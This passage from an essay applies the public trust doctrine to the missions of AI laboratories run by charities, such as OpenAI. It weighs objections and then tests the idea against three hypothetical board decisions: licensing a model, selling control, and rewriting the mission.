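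A rule that made such promises permanent would also discourage people from making them. A careful lawyer would advise the founders of the next laboratory to promise nothing, and they could then sell it to anyone they liked. Charity law reduces this problem by giving charities tax advantages and helping them attract donations in return for accepting a binding purpose. A public trust rule for missions would offer nothing comparable.

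Another objection is that a court may be unable to recover what was given away. When Illinois repealed the Lake Front Act, the lakebed was still there. If a company publishes the files that make up an AI model, people can copy them, and no court could recover every copy. Revoking the grant or ruling that the release had been void from the start would then be useless. This is a good reason to review some decisions before the board carries them out. California's right to 21 days' notice of a change of control at OpenAI could be more useful than a right to sue later. However, a company that has published one model still has its staff, its computers and its next model, and a court could restore control over those.

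Boards also need to be able to revise a mission as they learn. Wilde quotes an English judge who complained in 1859 that courts had felt bound to carry on charities "of the most useless description". A mission about AI could go out of date much faster than that of a village almshouse. Myers points out that OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while its website later described systems "generally smarter than humans". If a court had frozen the earlier definition, the board might have had to pursue a goal it no longer thought was right.

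A ban on surrendering a mission does not have to stop a board from changing how it pursues that mission. A board could change its definition of AGI, close a research programme or drop a safety test that did not work, as long as it was still trying to benefit humanity. Field wanted to preserve each legislature's freedom to respond to new circumstances, so a rule based on his opinion should protect a board's freedom to change its methods. It would sometimes be hard to tell a change of method from a retreat, because a board that cut its safety budget to ship a product sooner could easily say it was applying what it had learned.

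The vagueness of a mission like "benefit humanity" is a serious problem for a lawsuit about bad management. Nearly any successful product benefits someone, and a judge would have little basis for deciding whether a laboratory had helped humanity on balance. The vagueness matters much less for a ban on giving away control, because a judge can find out who appoints the directors without deciding what is good for humanity. It also makes control more important, because whoever has the authority to interpret a vague mission decides most of what it means.

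The objection about democracy is the hardest to answer. When the railroad lost the lakebed, control returned to an elected legislature, but if a court cancelled the sale of an AI company, control would return to a board that the public never elected. Huq describes an earlier dispute about private trustees with public responsibilities. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a trust to manage the data it would collect in a new district of Toronto. Ontario's privacy commissioner objected to the lack of independent oversight, concerned that the trust would have powers like a regulator's without answering to voters. Sidewalk Labs cancelled the whole project in 2020, so nobody found out whether the trust would have worked.

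Huq defends judges who enforce the public trust against the charge that they act undemocratically. He says that a country can be democratic without making every part of it answer to voters, and that nobody wants elected leaders to have complete power over the police or the running of elections. This is a good defence of judges because they have a recognised place in a constitution, but it works poorly for a laboratory's board, which has no such place.

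A better reply is that the rule would take a power away from the board without giving it any new one. The directors could not sell the company, but legislators could still regulate it, tax it or break it up. However, a strict ban would also stop a board from handing its laboratory to an elected government, even though that transfer might give the public more say. A rule for missions would therefore need something like Field's exception for transfers that promote the public's interest.

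### Three decisions for a board

Suppose a charity controls an AI company through a special class of shares, and the charity's founding certificate commits it to ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. Its board is voting on three proposals. Field made exceptions for transfers that promote the public's interest and for transfers that do not substantially impair the public's interest in what remains. These exceptions give a rough way to judge the proposals, though no court would be bound to use them.

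**Licensing one model.** A medical software firm offers $30 million a year for a five-year, non-exclusive licence to use one of the company's models in a tool that reads X-rays. This would probably pass on both grounds. The tool would help patients, much as a wharf helps ships, and the company would keep its other models and could still license this one to anyone else.

How easily the company could reverse the decision depends on how it delivers the model. If the model stays on the company's own computers and the firm submits X-rays over the internet, the company can cut off access in a few minutes, although it might have to pay damages. If the company hands over the model's files, the firm has its own copy. The contract can require the firm to delete that copy after five years, but the company may never know for certain whether the firm did.

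A license's terms matter more than the number of models it covers. Suppose the firm instead wanted exclusive rights to the company's most capable model and every later version for 99 years. The board would still own the company and would be licensing only one line of products. But the firm would control the part of the business the mission most depended on, rather like a railroad that owned only the mouth of the Chicago River.

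**Selling control.** An investor offers $60 billion for the charity's special shares, and the board plans to spend the money on vaccines and schools. The investor would then choose the company's directors and could decide which models to build, how carefully to test them and who could use them. The charity would have no more influence over AI than any other rich foundation.

Field's exception covered only parcels that promote the public's interest in the water itself, so the board could not rely on it by saying that vaccines and schools promote the public interest. Illinois could not have justified giving away the harbour by spending the money on hospitals. The closest equivalent for an AI charity would be to spend the $60 billion on making AI safer or more widely available. The board would then have a much better argument, especially if the company was falling behind its competitors and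 its shares would soon be worth far less.

The sale would still be hard to justify under the other exception, which requires a judge to look at what remains. The public's interest in the laboratory came from the charity's power to overrule people who wanted to make money from it, and the sale would end that power. A board might pass this test if it sold one of several laboratories, but almost certainly not if it sold its only one.

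The decision would also be very hard to reverse. The charity could negotiate a right to buy the shares back, but the price might have risen far beyond what it could afford. It could ask the investor to promise to respect the mission, but the promise would protect the mission only if the charity was willing to sue. The buyer of a business does not automatically take on the company's duty to a mission, whereas the buyer of an English riverbed had to respect the public's right of passage. Not For Private Gain made this point about OpenAI, whose earlier operating agreement had put the mission above investors' interests. OpenAI had created that duty by contract, so its new corporation would not have had it unless someone wrote it in again.

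The answer might change if the buyer were another charity with the same purpose and an equally independent board. The transfer would then be more like Daniel resigning in favour of a new trustee than like selling the harbour. A court would ask whether the new board had really accepted the duty and whether an attorney general could enforce it. If so, the public would have lost very little apart from the original directors.

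**Rewriting the mission.** The board votes to replace "benefits humanity" with "advances the science of computing". It sells nothing, the same directors stay in charge, and they could vote to restore the old wording next month. If a judge asked only who controlled the company and whether the decision was reversible, this would look like the safest of the three proposals. Field's exceptions would not help the judge much either, because they cover pieces of property that a state transfers to someone else.

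Yet this proposal comes closest to a trustee excusing itself from its duty. An Arizona case is a better guide to it than *Illinois Central*. Legislators there told the courts to ignore the public trust when dividing up the state's rivers, and the state's supreme court struck the instruction down. The legislators had tried to change the terms on which the state held the rivers, without giving them to anyone.

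For a charity, the California cases lead to much the same result more directly. If the charity changed its purpose, everything it already owned would still have to serve the old one unless a court allowed the directors to use it for the new one. A public benefit corporation that had never been a charity could usually change its purpose if enough shareholders agreed, and comparing its mission to a harbour held in public trust would not prevent that.

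A board that wanted to drop its mission would probably do it gradually. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* shows that when OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission in its tax filings, it also dropped the phrase about being unconstrained by a need for financial return. A board could make a series of small edits like these to its founding certificate, each too minor to justify a lawsuit, just as a state could sell a harbour one acre at a time. A judge would have to compare the latest wording with the original, not just with the previous version.

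Although the board could restore the mission's old wording at any time, it could not undo what had happened in the meantime. Researchers who had joined for the mission might have left, and the company might have signed long contracts that made sense only under the new purpose. If it had also published a powerful model that the old mission would have required it to withhold, restoring the mission would not bring the model back.
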